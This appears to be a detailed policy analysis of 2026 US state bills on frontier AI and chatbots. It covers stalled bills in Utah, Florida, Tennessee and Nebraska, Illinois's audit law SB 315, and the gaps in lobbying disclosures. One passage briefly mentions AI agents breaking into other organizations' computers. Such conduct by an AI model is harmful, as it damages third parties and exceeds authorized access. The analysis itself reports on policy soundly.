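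Parents who blame technology companies for their children's deaths campaigned to revive the bill. Jennie DeSerio, who believes TikTok's recommendations led to her son's suicide in 2022, and eight other parents wrote to Cox and the legislative leaders, calling HB 286 "the bare minimum" and criticizing the White House for offering no specific objection. In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers told President Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing Utah to abandon such legislation, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*.

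Melissa McKay, who runs a children's advocacy group in Utah, told Axios that the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill. Her account seems about right, and it is more modest than the headlines about the White House killing the bill. Legislative leaders had already set the bill aside when the memo arrived, and the memo gave them a reason not to take it up again.

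### Did the child-safety exception apply?

Trump's December 2025 order told White House advisers to leave state child-safety laws out of the preemption they proposed to Congress. That instruction did not bar officials from lobbying against state bills, so the memo opposing HB 286 did not breach it. But critics had a fair political complaint, because the administration had said it would let states protect children. It opposed HB 286 even though supporters presented the bill as a child-safety and transparency measure (Mintz, 2026).

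In substance, the exception fit about half of the bill. The child protection plan was about child safety, but the plan covering biological weapons and runaway models was not. NetChoice, the technology trade association, made the same distinction when it opposed a similar Tennessee bill, arguing that public safety plans and disclosures about catastrophic risk "fall well outside any child safety exception".

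That reading of the exception is sound, but it also suggests an obvious compromise. Legislators could have deleted the catastrophic-risk duties and kept the child protection plan, which was in a separate section. The White House asked for something close to this in Tennessee two months later, but in Utah it apparently called the whole bill unfixable and proposed no cuts.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told The Daily Signal that if Republican states passed serious rules, people would expect at least as much from the federal framework the White House was drafting. That would explain why officials cared about a state with few AI developers, though Toscano was inferring their motives.

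### The chatbot bill that leaders supported

Fiefia had a second bill, HB 438, on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. It would have made operators label advertisements, direct users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services and remind minors that they were talking to an AI. The version the House debated required a reminder every hour. The last version required one every three hours, according to the Better Utah Institute.

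This bill had the support that HB 286 lacked. Schultz promised that the House would "for sure" move it forward, and Cullimore sponsored it in the Senate. A House committee approved it 8–1 on February 12, the same day as the memo against HB 286, and the full House passed it 68–1 eight days later. On the evening of March 5, Cullimore offered a fifth rewrite, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), and the Senate voted it down 12–15 that day, three votes short of a majority.

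Nobody has reported White House pressure against HB 438. Cox counted its failure among his frustrations with the session, and he said the White House wanted states to do everything they could to protect children.

Even if the White House had never written and the House had passed HB 286, Fiefia's frontier bill would have gone to a Senate that rejected a narrower AI bill bearing the majority leader's name, and the majority leader opposed HB 286. The vote might have split differently, but HB 286 was never close to becoming law.

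Utah's legislators had supported some disclosure requirements, and in 2024 they passed the first state law requiring companies to disclose when people are dealing with generative AI. In 2026 they passed 541 of the 1,015 bills filed, according to McKellar, Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Utah Legislature ends with feelings of one long 'Groundhog Day'*. One was HB 276, which JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) identifies as the Digital Content Provenance Standards Act. Provenance data show where an image or video came from and how someone has altered it. Cox signed the bill on March 24, so Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) is wrong to report that Utah passed none of its AI bills.

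Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he expected the debate to resume in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill. He told KSL that he would spend the months between sessions refining his approach with the industry. It will be hard to strengthen the bill while working with the industry.

### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

DeSantis announced his AI Bill of Rights in early December 2025. House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican, had already set aside the following week for committee hearings on AI. On the first day, Trump announced that he would sign his order against state AI laws. Florida Phoenix's *'AI Week' crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025) describes how the dispute between the president and the governor took over the hearings.

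The bill mainly concerned chatbots, personal data and digital likenesses, and its disclosure duties were light. Chatbot operators would have had to tell users at the start, and periodically afterward, that they were dealing with a machine. Operators of companion chatbots would have needed a parent's consent to open an account for a minor. A company that failed to fix a violation within 45 days would have faced fines of $50,000, and could have owed up to $10,000 to a child to whom it recklessly gave access (Caputo, 2026, *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate — but House won't touch it*). The bill would also have limited state contracts with certain AI vendors and let parents keep their children from using AI tools at school.

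MultiState's *Inside Florida's "AI Bill of Rights"* points out that, despite its name, the bill would have created no new rights, because those it listed applied only "in accordance with existing law." The enforceable parts were the specific rules on companies and agencies.

Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2025) records that two committees approved the bill 10–0 and 18–0, and that the Senate passed it 35–2 on March 4, 2026. The House took no action on it, and it died when the regular session ended on March 13. Perez had sent a companion bill, HB 1395, to four committees, according to The Daily Signal, and ClickOrlando's *'Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights' frozen in Florida House* (2026) reported on February 20 that none had held a hearing.

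DeSantis then put AI on the agenda for a special session beginning April 28, using a power that the governors in the earlier cases either lacked or did not need. Florida's constitution lets the governor call a special session and limits it to the subjects he names, unless two-thirds of each chamber agree to add others (Florida Governor's Office, *Proclamation*). Senator Jason Brodeur refiled the bill as SB 2-D, and the Senate passed it 37–1 on the session's first day. The House sent it to a technology budget subcommittee, where it died on April 29 (Florida Senate, *SB 2-D*, 2026).

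Perez said nobody had filed bills on the subject before the session started. This was true only of the House, since Brodeur had filed SB 2-D in the Senate on April 24. DeSantis complained that "not a single Republican House member could even be bothered to file a bill" (Mitchell, 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*).

### Perez's reasons

Perez said that the federal government should regulate AI, and in March he described the House and the White House as "on the same page". Sources told The Daily Signal that the White House had contacted him and his staff in February about opposing the bill. A White House official responded that the administration supported rules protecting minors and that any reporting to the contrary was "fatally flawed". A person close to the House leadership said that Perez had opposed the bill before he heard from Washington. Other evidence supports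 that account, although Perez would also benefit from not appearing to have been pressured.

Perez and DeSantis were already feuding, and relations between the two chambers were so bad in March that they had barely begun to settle the state budget. In the April session, the House dealt only with redistricting, for which DeSantis had proposed a new map. It took up none of his priority bills, including one on childhood vaccination, according to The Florida Channel's *4/28/26 Capitol Update Extended* (2026). The vaccination bill had nothing to do with the White House's AI policy, and Perez set it aside too, so he probably did not need a phone call from Washington to set aside the AI bill.

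The administration's position still helped Perez by letting him present his refusal to deal with DeSantis as loyalty to Trump. Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC that had attacked Alex Bores in New York, endorsed Perez in April. By then he had already refused to take up the bill once, so the endorsement looks more like a reward for his opposition than a cause of it.

At a press conference before the special session, covered in Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026), DeSantis predicted that voters would ask why House members were "siding with big tech". This pressure didn't work, possibly because few members feared losing their seats over chatbot legislation.

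### Why a majority could not force a vote

Nobody knows whether Florida's House would have passed the bill. The lopsided Senate votes for it suggest that many Republican representatives would have found it awkward to oppose, which would give a hostile speaker a reason not to hold a vote.

Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg Government that speakers and governors "occupy a choke point in politics" and may be intimidated there. A speaker's power to block a bill is in some ways stronger than a governor's. When Glenn Youngkin, also a Republican, vetoed Virginia's high-risk AI bill, he had to give written reasons, and the legislature could try to override him. Perez only had to answer reporters' questions, and legislators have no override vote for a bill that the speaker does not bring up.

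A majority of members can overrule their leaders, so Utah's representatives could have voted to bring HB 286 back to the floor. But a member who tries this for a colleague's bill risks losing the leaders' goodwill, which he needs for every other bill he cares about. Fiefia also had two other bills moving that session, HB 438 and one on moving personal data between social media services, and both depended on the leaders' cooperation.

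A Republican operative suggested to Mitchell that DeSantis could call another session after Perez's time as speaker ended in November, but DeSantis's own term ends in January 2027.

### Tennessee, Nebraska and Missouri

Republican sponsors in Tennessee and Nebraska introduced bills much like HB 286 that combined a plan for catastrophic risks with a plan for child safety. Legislators rewrote both, and only Tennessee's passed a chamber.

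On April 7, Senator Ken Yager told a Tennessee Senate committee that the White House had called that morning and that an amendment it had suggested would delete parts of his bill, SB 2171. He said the bill now covered "only chatbots", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A week later, StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) still listed plans for catastrophic risks among the bill's requirements, so it is unclear how much the amendment removed. The Senate sent the bill back to committee on April 15. The House passed its own version 94–0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but the Senate never voted on it.

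Nebraska's single legislative chamber is officially nonpartisan, but Republicans hold most of the seats. No one testified against Senator Tanya Storer's LB 1083 at its February hearing, and the state attorney general's office spoke in favor. White House officials also contacted lawmakers there, Axios reported. The committee then replaced the bill's text with another senator's chatbot bill and approved it 7–0, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026). That version died in April without a floor vote. By then the legislature had passed a separate chatbot safety law, LB 525, by 49–0, according to LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026).

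| Bill (2026) | Subject | Reported White House contact | Best result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Frontier models, children's chatbots | Memo and calls | Committee, 8–0 | No floor vote |
| Utah HB 438 | Companion chatbots | None | House, 68–1 | Defeated in Senate |
| Utah HB 276 | Digital content provenance | None | Both chambers | Signed |
| Florida SB 482, SB 2-D | Chatbots, data, likenesses | Contact with speaker | Senate, 35–2 and 37–1 | No House vote |
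| Tennessee SB 2171, HB 1898 | Frontier models, then mostly chatbots | Call to sponsor | House, 94–0 | No Senate vote |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Frontier models, then chatbots | Contact with lawmakers | Committee, 7–0 | No floor vote |
| Nebraska LB 525 | Chatbots | None | Legislature, 49–0 | Signed |

Missouri is the clearest case of federal money affecting the debate over a bill. Senator Joe Nicola's bill made the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it caused. He told The Daily Signal that two fellow Republicans had stalled it on the floor because they feared losing almost $90 million in rural broadband funds. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* gives the figure as $900 million. Nicola then called the White House, where an official told him that the bill was too broad and that some of its penalties were "a bit steep". He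 was soon working on his eleventh draft.

Chatbot rules did better than frontier rules in Republican states. Idaho also enacted a chatbot law in 2026, according to WashU Law's list of AI statutes. MultiState concludes that the administration was blocking California-style safety requirements while letting states pass protections for children. Florida's failed bill does not fit that pattern well, because it contained mostly protections for children.

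The administration's preference for chatbot bills did not always mean lighter regulation. Storer's original version of Nebraska's LB 1083 would mostly have required companies to publish their plans and report what went wrong. The text that replaced it would have banned minors from using chatbots with human-like features and let users sue for up to $10,000 per incident.

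## Illinois: an audit requirement passes almost unanimously

Utah's HB 286 never got a vote of the full House. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties on frontier developers and adds a yearly outside audit, which legislators in California and New York had cut from their own bills. The Illinois Senate passed it 52–5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it 110–0 six days later. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on July 6. Its passage is some evidence against the idea that stronger bills usually fail.

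### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its main definitions from California's SB 53, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in yearly revenue for a large developer.

As in California and New York, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Incident reports are due to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, the same deadline as in New York. Illinois adopted California's narrow definition of an incident.

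From 2027, large developers must also register with the emergency management agency and pay fees, much as in New York. From 2028, they must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency reports. Because those requirements include following its own framework, the audit mostly tests whether the company did what it promised, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

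According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Engrossed*, the version the Senate sent to the House, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, so developers may worry more about an audit report that describes broken promises than about the fine. As in New York, the penalties apply only to large developers.

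The Illinois act also bars cities from regulating frontier models, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists among the act's distinctive features. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who reports a violation in good faith, while SB 53's own protections cover only employees who work on safety risks. A developer can satisfy the Illinois law by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires equivalent audits.

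### OpenAI's bill and Anthropic's bill

The session began with rival bills, two of them filed by Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, on February 3. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) resembled California's law and already had the final act's title. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) went further, requiring a child protection plan for chatbots and outside audits of large developers. Anthropic supported SB 3261.

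The next day Senator Bill Cunningham, another Democrat, introduced SB 3444, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had to have published a safety plan and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said this approach reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

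*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Two law professors Munis interviewed agreed that it required very little. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law typically doesn't consider a company's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous. By Munis's account, SB 3261 would instead have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

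In April, senators held two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills. Both companies hired lobbyists in Springfield and took part in private negotiations, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). The negotiators put their agreement into SB 315, a bill from January 2025 that had remained in the Senate under the title "BUSINESS-TECH". Illinois leaders file many such placeholders, known as shell bills, so they can add new text late in a session and skip the early legislative steps.

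SB 315 combined the California framework of SB 3312 with the audits of SB 3261. It dropped OpenAI's liability shield and the child protection plan that Anthropic had favored, so each company lost the provision that most distinguished its bill. Edly-Allen told Moore that she had switched because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the talks. OpenAI gave up more, because the shield was the main point of SB 3444, while the audits Anthropic had supported survived. However, OpenAI did not face any new liability.

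Both companies then supported SB 315. OpenAI did so in a statement from its vice president Ann O'Leary, and Anthropic did so through a lobbyist at a committee hearing. Cunningham became a co-sponsor.

The House had been working on a separate bill, HB 4705 from Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat. It kept the child protection plan and had Anthropic's support. In mid-May, Moore thought it was unclear whether the two chambers would agree. The House eventually passed the Senate's text unchanged, with Didech as its sponsor.

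### Ten days of amendments

On May 11, Edly-Allen filed the first full text of SB 315 as an amendment (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026). It would have started the audits in January 2027, and it set almost no requirements for who could carry them out, except that they had to follow "best practices". John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, told the committee on May 13 that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor.

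Edly-Allen's rewrite of May 19, a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), answered him. It requires auditors with demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the audited company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, a reprint of a Capitol News Illinois story, attributes the changes to requests from the emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

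The rewrite also delayed the frameworks and the audits until 2028. The public loses little from the delay to the frameworks, because SB 53 has required the same companies to publish them since January 2026, but there is no similar substitute for the audits.

Some smaller changes favored the companies:

- Under the May 11 text, the auditor had to list any instance of noncompliance it identified. The final law asks whether the company "substantially complied" and for a description of material deviations.
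- The May 11 text let state officials see the audit report with only the redactions that federal law required. The final law also lets the company remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, so officials may see no more than the public does.
- A company may now make auditors read documents on its premises and limit their note-taking.

The rewrite added a statement that the act creates no private right of action. The May 11 text already let only the attorney general recover penalties, so the addition did not take away a right to sue. But companies had a good reason to want the statement in writing, given the lawsuits under Illinois's 2008 law on fingerprints and face scans.

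Republicans became sponsors after the bill set qualifications for auditors. Senator Sue Rezin joined on May 20, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that Curran joined on May 27, the day of the House vote. Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch and the House Republican leader, Tony McCombie, joined the same day. No committee member voted against the bill.

### The case against the audits

The trade associations still opposed the bill. Ninia Linero of TechNet told the Senate committee on May 20, after the rewrite, that it would make private companies judge AI safety "without established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails". In *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice called the audit requirement an "impossible compliance burden" because there were no certified auditors or established methods for frontier models. It also objected that the bill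 did not define "unreasonable catastrophic risk", a phrase that does not appear in the bill. In its *Letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315*, the Consumer Technology Association warned that there were too few qualified auditors and asked Illinois to wait for results from other states.

After the bill passed, CCIA's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) raised similar concerns about the audits. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026) asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least use an amendatory veto to strike the audit section. An amendatory veto returns a bill to legislators with specific changes, and the bill dies unless they accept the changes or override the governor. NetChoice did not ask him to strike any other section, which suggests that its members could accept the rest.

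Edly-Allen replied that the state needed "outside reporting rather than reporting from within". The sponsors also addressed the objection in the rewritten bill, which set qualifications for auditors and gave them until 2028 to prepare.

The associations are right that there is no agreed way to audit a frontier developer. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, where professional bodies have written detailed rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to start looking for auditors early, because accounting firms may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no audit experience.

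The objection is weaker than it sounds because Illinois auditors do not have to decide whether a model is safe. If a company's framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, the auditor can look for the test results. Auditors will still need to use judgment on some questions, such as whether the executive in charge of safety has enough power. Waiting for qualified auditors before requiring audits is also somewhat circular, since few firms will train people for work that nobody has to buy. California may help, because it must publish criteria for independent AI evaluators by May 2027, more than seven months before the Illinois audits begin.

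Vague standards could also hurt the public if, as Bullock expects, auditors compete for business by being lenient. The Illinois rule against paying for a favorable result does not prevent a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year.

### Why the developers and their trade groups split

OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay for the audits they supported, while most members of the associations that opposed the audits would not. One reason for the disagreement is that the associations represent companies with different interests. TechNet's members include Google and NetChoice's include Meta, both of which train large models but did not join OpenAI and Anthropic in testifying for the bill. An association may also oppose a rule that applies to few of its members because it fears a precedent for laws that would apply to the rest.

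Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which had run ads against New York's RAISE Act, told senators on behalf of startups that audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt, but Kudon replied that $500 million would soon be ordinary in AI, and that small companies that adapt large open models could fall within the definition of a frontier developer.

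He had a point about the definition. The law counts the computing used in both the original training run and later fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether a startup that modifies someone else's model must include the original run. The May 19 rewrite had a passage on modified models, but legislators dropped it before the Senate voted. Even if the startup had to include the original run, it would need to produce only a short transparency report and incident reports, and would not need an audit.

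The developers had their own reasons to accept audits. They prefer to follow one set of rules across several large states, and OpenAI called the result a "de facto nationwide approach". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that on the day the House voted, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit the three states' laws. Supporting a modest law also helps a company argue against a stricter one. Because the audits apply to every large developer, a company that already spends heavily on safety isn't at a disadvantage to a competitor that spends less.

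Kudon objected that by requiring audits, Illinois was departing from the principle of three states with the same framework. That is true, but an audit does not conflict with anything California or New York requires.

### Three statutes compared

The audits are the main difference between the Illinois act and its models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
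| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
| Published documents | Safety framework, transparency reports | The same | The same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
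| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Largest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits, 2028 |

Some summaries still give outdated New York figures. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York counts only models with more than $100 million in computing costs and defines a catastrophe as harm to 100 people. Both figures come from the June 2025 bill, which the March 2026 amendment replaced.

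Latham & Watkins expects developers who already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until 2028. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) also describes the act as modeled on those laws.

### Explanations for the vote

Illinois legislators could copy an enacted text, which made most of their bill easy to defend. Michigan's HB 4668, which would also require yearly outside audits, had no such model. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced it in June 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier law. It had not become law by July 2026, when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine counted Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive frontier law. The bill will expire if it has not passed when Michigan's two-year session ends in December.

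But Utah's HB 286 borrowed California's thresholds and much of its approach and still failed. Copying also cannot explain the audit requirement, the one major duty in SB 315 that neither California nor New York had enacted.

The small number of companies covered also only partly explains the lopsided vote. Crowell & Moring write that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Illinois banks, hospitals and retailers had no reason to testify against SB 315, though they might have opposed a bill on high-risk AI. But the California and New York bills covered about as few companies and still lost their audits.

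Pritzker's ambitions help explain why he signed the bill more than why it passed. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* describes him as a potential presidential candidate, and the law let him draw a contrast with Washington. At the signing he said that many in Congress were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reported. House Republicans had no wish to help a Democrat run for president, yet none of them voted against the bill.

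Legislators also had new evidence of risk. Scott Wisor of Secure AI testified that three leading companies had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public as too dangerous. This evidence probably made it harder to vote against the bill, but legislators in Tennessee and Nebraska had access to the same reports, and frontier duties were in trouble there that spring. The best-known incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers, became public only after Pritzker signed the bill.

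The White House had lobbied against frontier bills in those Republican states. Capitol News Illinois's accounts of the Illinois debate mention no similar effort, and the White House had little influence over the state's Democratic-controlled legislature. Trump was also considering an order on how developers should report powerful models to federal officials, which made it easier for an Illinois Republican to support a frontier bill without seeming to defy him. He signed such an order in June, setting up a voluntary review.

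Company support is the explanation that best fits the survival of the audit requirement. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before it passed, but OpenAI had not, and that bill lost its audit requirement a week before the final votes. In Illinois, both companies backed a bill that already required audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that a "key voice in the debate had a sudden change of heart", which must mean OpenAI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes Illinois as facing a fierce technology lobby that did not include Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators who wanted to vote yes could tell the associations that two of the companies they were about to regulate had no objection.

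SB 3444, backed by OpenAI, and SB 3261, backed by Anthropic, both stalled, and only the compromise between them passed. Leaders of both parties also backed the compromise, which they never did for Fiefia's bills in Utah or DeSantis's in Florida. The public record does not show whether the companies' agreement won over the leaders or the leaders pushed the companies to agree.

Massachusetts is now a poor example of a state where these bills fail. Its frontier AI bill, S. 2630, had not passed when Illinois acted, but in July 2026 both chambers passed a measure that includes incident reporting by frontier developers.

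SB 315 is stronger only by comparison with the two laws before it. It lacks a ban on dangerous releases, a shutdown requirement and new liability for disasters, three provisions that helped make SB 1047 so contentious in 2024. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers had built on what they "believed were politically achievable given the realities on the ground". He worried that such modest standards could become the long-term norm.

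## What lobbying records show and what they leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic hired lobbyists in Springfield and helped settle the text of Illinois's SB 315 in private talks. The public learns about such work mainly from lobbying disclosures, which state law requires from people who pay to influence legislation. These reports show fairly well who paid and how much. In California and New York, though, they don't show what the lobbyists asked for or how much was spent on any one bill.

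### What California and New York make lobbyists report

California requires lobbyists, lobbying firms and the organizations that employ them to file quarterly reports with the Secretary of State, according to that office. The reports are due one month after the quarter ends. An organization that employs no lobbyist must still file if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state government.

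According to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), an employer reports its total lobbying spending for the quarter, divided into pay for its own lobbyists, fees to outside firms, meals and gifts, and other costs such as overhead. It also lists the bills it "actively lobbied", meaning that someone spoke to an official on its behalf to influence the bill, or had instructions to. It leaves out bills that it only monitored, and it may describe a bill instead of giving the number. The commission adds that the reports cover attempts to influence the governor's decision to sign or veto a bill.

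The manual includes sample forms filled out for an invented association. The association's lobbyist itemizes a $9.50 get-well basket for a senator's daughter, but the forms have no space to show whether the association supports or opposes the five bills it lists.

New York requires lobbyists to report six times a year and list the bill numbers they worked on, according to the statute on CounselStack, a legal database. Clients that expect to spend more than $5,000 a year on lobbying must file their own reports by July 15 and January 15, according to CounselStack's *Semi-annual reports*. *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 19 § 943.11* also requires lobbyists to identify the officials or offices they met and the target of any campaign to mobilize the public.

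| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists' reports | Every quarter | Every two months |
| Clients' reports | Every quarter | Twice a year |
| Bills lobbied on | Listed | Listed |
| Officials lobbied | Not listed | Listed |
| Client's position on each bill | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Money spent on each bill | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Some states record lobbyists' positions on bills. Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government in New York, names Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin in *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026). Because Colorado records positions, the public can see that a teachers' union was only monitoring the 2025 revision of the state's AI law. A New York bill, *Senate Bill S9557B* (New York State Senate, 2026), would add positions to that state's reports, and was in an Assembly committee at the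 end of May 2026.

Virginia does not require lobbyists to name the bills they work on, and VPAP, a nonprofit that publishes data on Virginia politics, found that fewer than one in five clients name them. The filings are therefore a poor guide to who fought HB 2094, the high-risk AI bill that Governor Youngkin vetoed.

The reports also arrive too late to affect most decisions. Newsom vetoed the children's chatbot bill AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, but the reports covering the last weeks of the session were not due until October 31. All the other California vetoes described earlier came before October 31 of their respective years. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, and New York clients had until January 15 to report on the second half of the year.

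### One filing divided by its bills

The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, paid the lobbying firm Deveau Burr Group $26,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to filings collected in California Target Book's *California Technology Innovation and Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). The filing lists nine bills, including SB 886, which concerns data centers. The payment averages about $2,889 per bill.

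We can learn almost nothing about SB 886 from that figure, because the firm may have spent most of the quarter on one bill and made a single phone call about another. The total also excludes anything the coalition spent on its own staff.

The filing lists $130,000 in payments from the coalition to the firm since the two-year session began in January 2025, an average of exactly $26,000 per quarter over five quarters. The coalition was apparently paying a flat retainer, so SB 886, which did not exist until January 13, 2026, probably cost it nothing extra.

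Another client of the same firm, the CalAsian Chamber of Commerce, listed the same nine bills and one more that quarter. It paid $35,000, or $3,500 per bill. The two clients' averages differ by a fifth because their contracts were different, and there is no reason to think the firm worked harder on SB 886 for one than for the other.

Dividing spending equally is inaccurate even in the manual's invented example, where the association spends $116,556.96 on five bills and one regulation, or about $19,426 each. The association paid $9,000 of that to an outside firm whose report lists only three of the bills, so none of the fee can have gone to the other two.

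The calculation makes even less sense for large organizations. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, listed 45 bills in the same quarter, including SB 947 on workplace AI, SB 1119 on children's chatbots, SB 813 on AI evaluators and SB 1246 on self-driving cars. Amazon listed 18 bills and also the subject "Artificial Intelligence", with no bill number.

The same problem affects claims about individual bills. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that social media companies spent over $1 million on new lobbyists against AB 1064 in the last week of the 2025 session. Daily Journal (2026) found that Google's and Meta's lobbying jumped in the second half of that year and that both companies listed the bill. That fits her claim, but each lobbying report covers three months and dozens of bills, so the reports cannot confirm how much was spent on one bill in one week. She also said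 the bill never reached the governor, but he vetoed it.

### Where the $39 million went

Companies involved in AI and cryptocurrency spent more than $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). The total includes lobbying, campaign money and behested payments, which are gifts to charities and other nonprofits at an official's request. News reports often incorrectly describe the whole amount as the technology industry's lobbying spending.

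| Company, 2025 | Lobbying | Campaign money | Behested payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least $4.6 million | More than $25 million | $1,245,000 |
| Google | More than $3.5 million | $5 million to one committee | $10,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $300,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic | More than $200,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Coinbase | $200,000 | $155,000 | $95,000 |
| OpenAI | More than $155,000 | Not given | Not given |

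These six companies spent about $9 million on lobbying, less than a quarter of the $39 million. Most of the rest was election money that committees had not yet spent. Meta put $20 million into its own committee in July 2025, and Meta and Google each gave $5 million to another committee, California Leads. Since the committees were preparing for the 2026 elections, hardly any of that money could have paid for work on SB 53 or AB 1064.

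Oil and gas companies spent a similar total in California that year, but almost $34 million of it went to lobbying, while technology companies spent their money on legislative elections.

Google's lobbying spending is weak evidence that money decides the fate of AI bills. The company spent $10 million in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and about $3.5 million in 2025, when he signed SB 53. But in 2024 Google was also fighting a bill to fund journalism, and nobody can separate its spending on the two campaigns. The comparison also doesn't account for SB 53 being much weaker than SB 1047.

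Some 2024 spending was also reported twice. CalMatters (2025) found that $7 million of Google's money went to the trade association CCIA, which reported spending nearly $7.4 million that year. Both organizations must report the payment, so adding their totals counts the $7 million twice. The statewide record of $540 million for 2024 includes double counting of this kind.

OpenAI first reported lobbying California officials in 2024, when it spent nearly $140,000 and opposed SB 1047. Google spent about 70 times as much, but OpenAI's later change of position in Illinois probably had more influence than any spending by Google's trade groups there.

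California counts the cost of urging people to call their legislators as a lobbying payment, but lobbying reports may leave out other ads. Tech Policy Press counted the roughly $10,000 that TechNet spent on digital ads against AB 1064 separately from the nearly $200,000 that TechNet reported for lobbying in the first half of 2025. The industry also paid for ads against New York's RAISE Act separately from its lobbyists in Albany.

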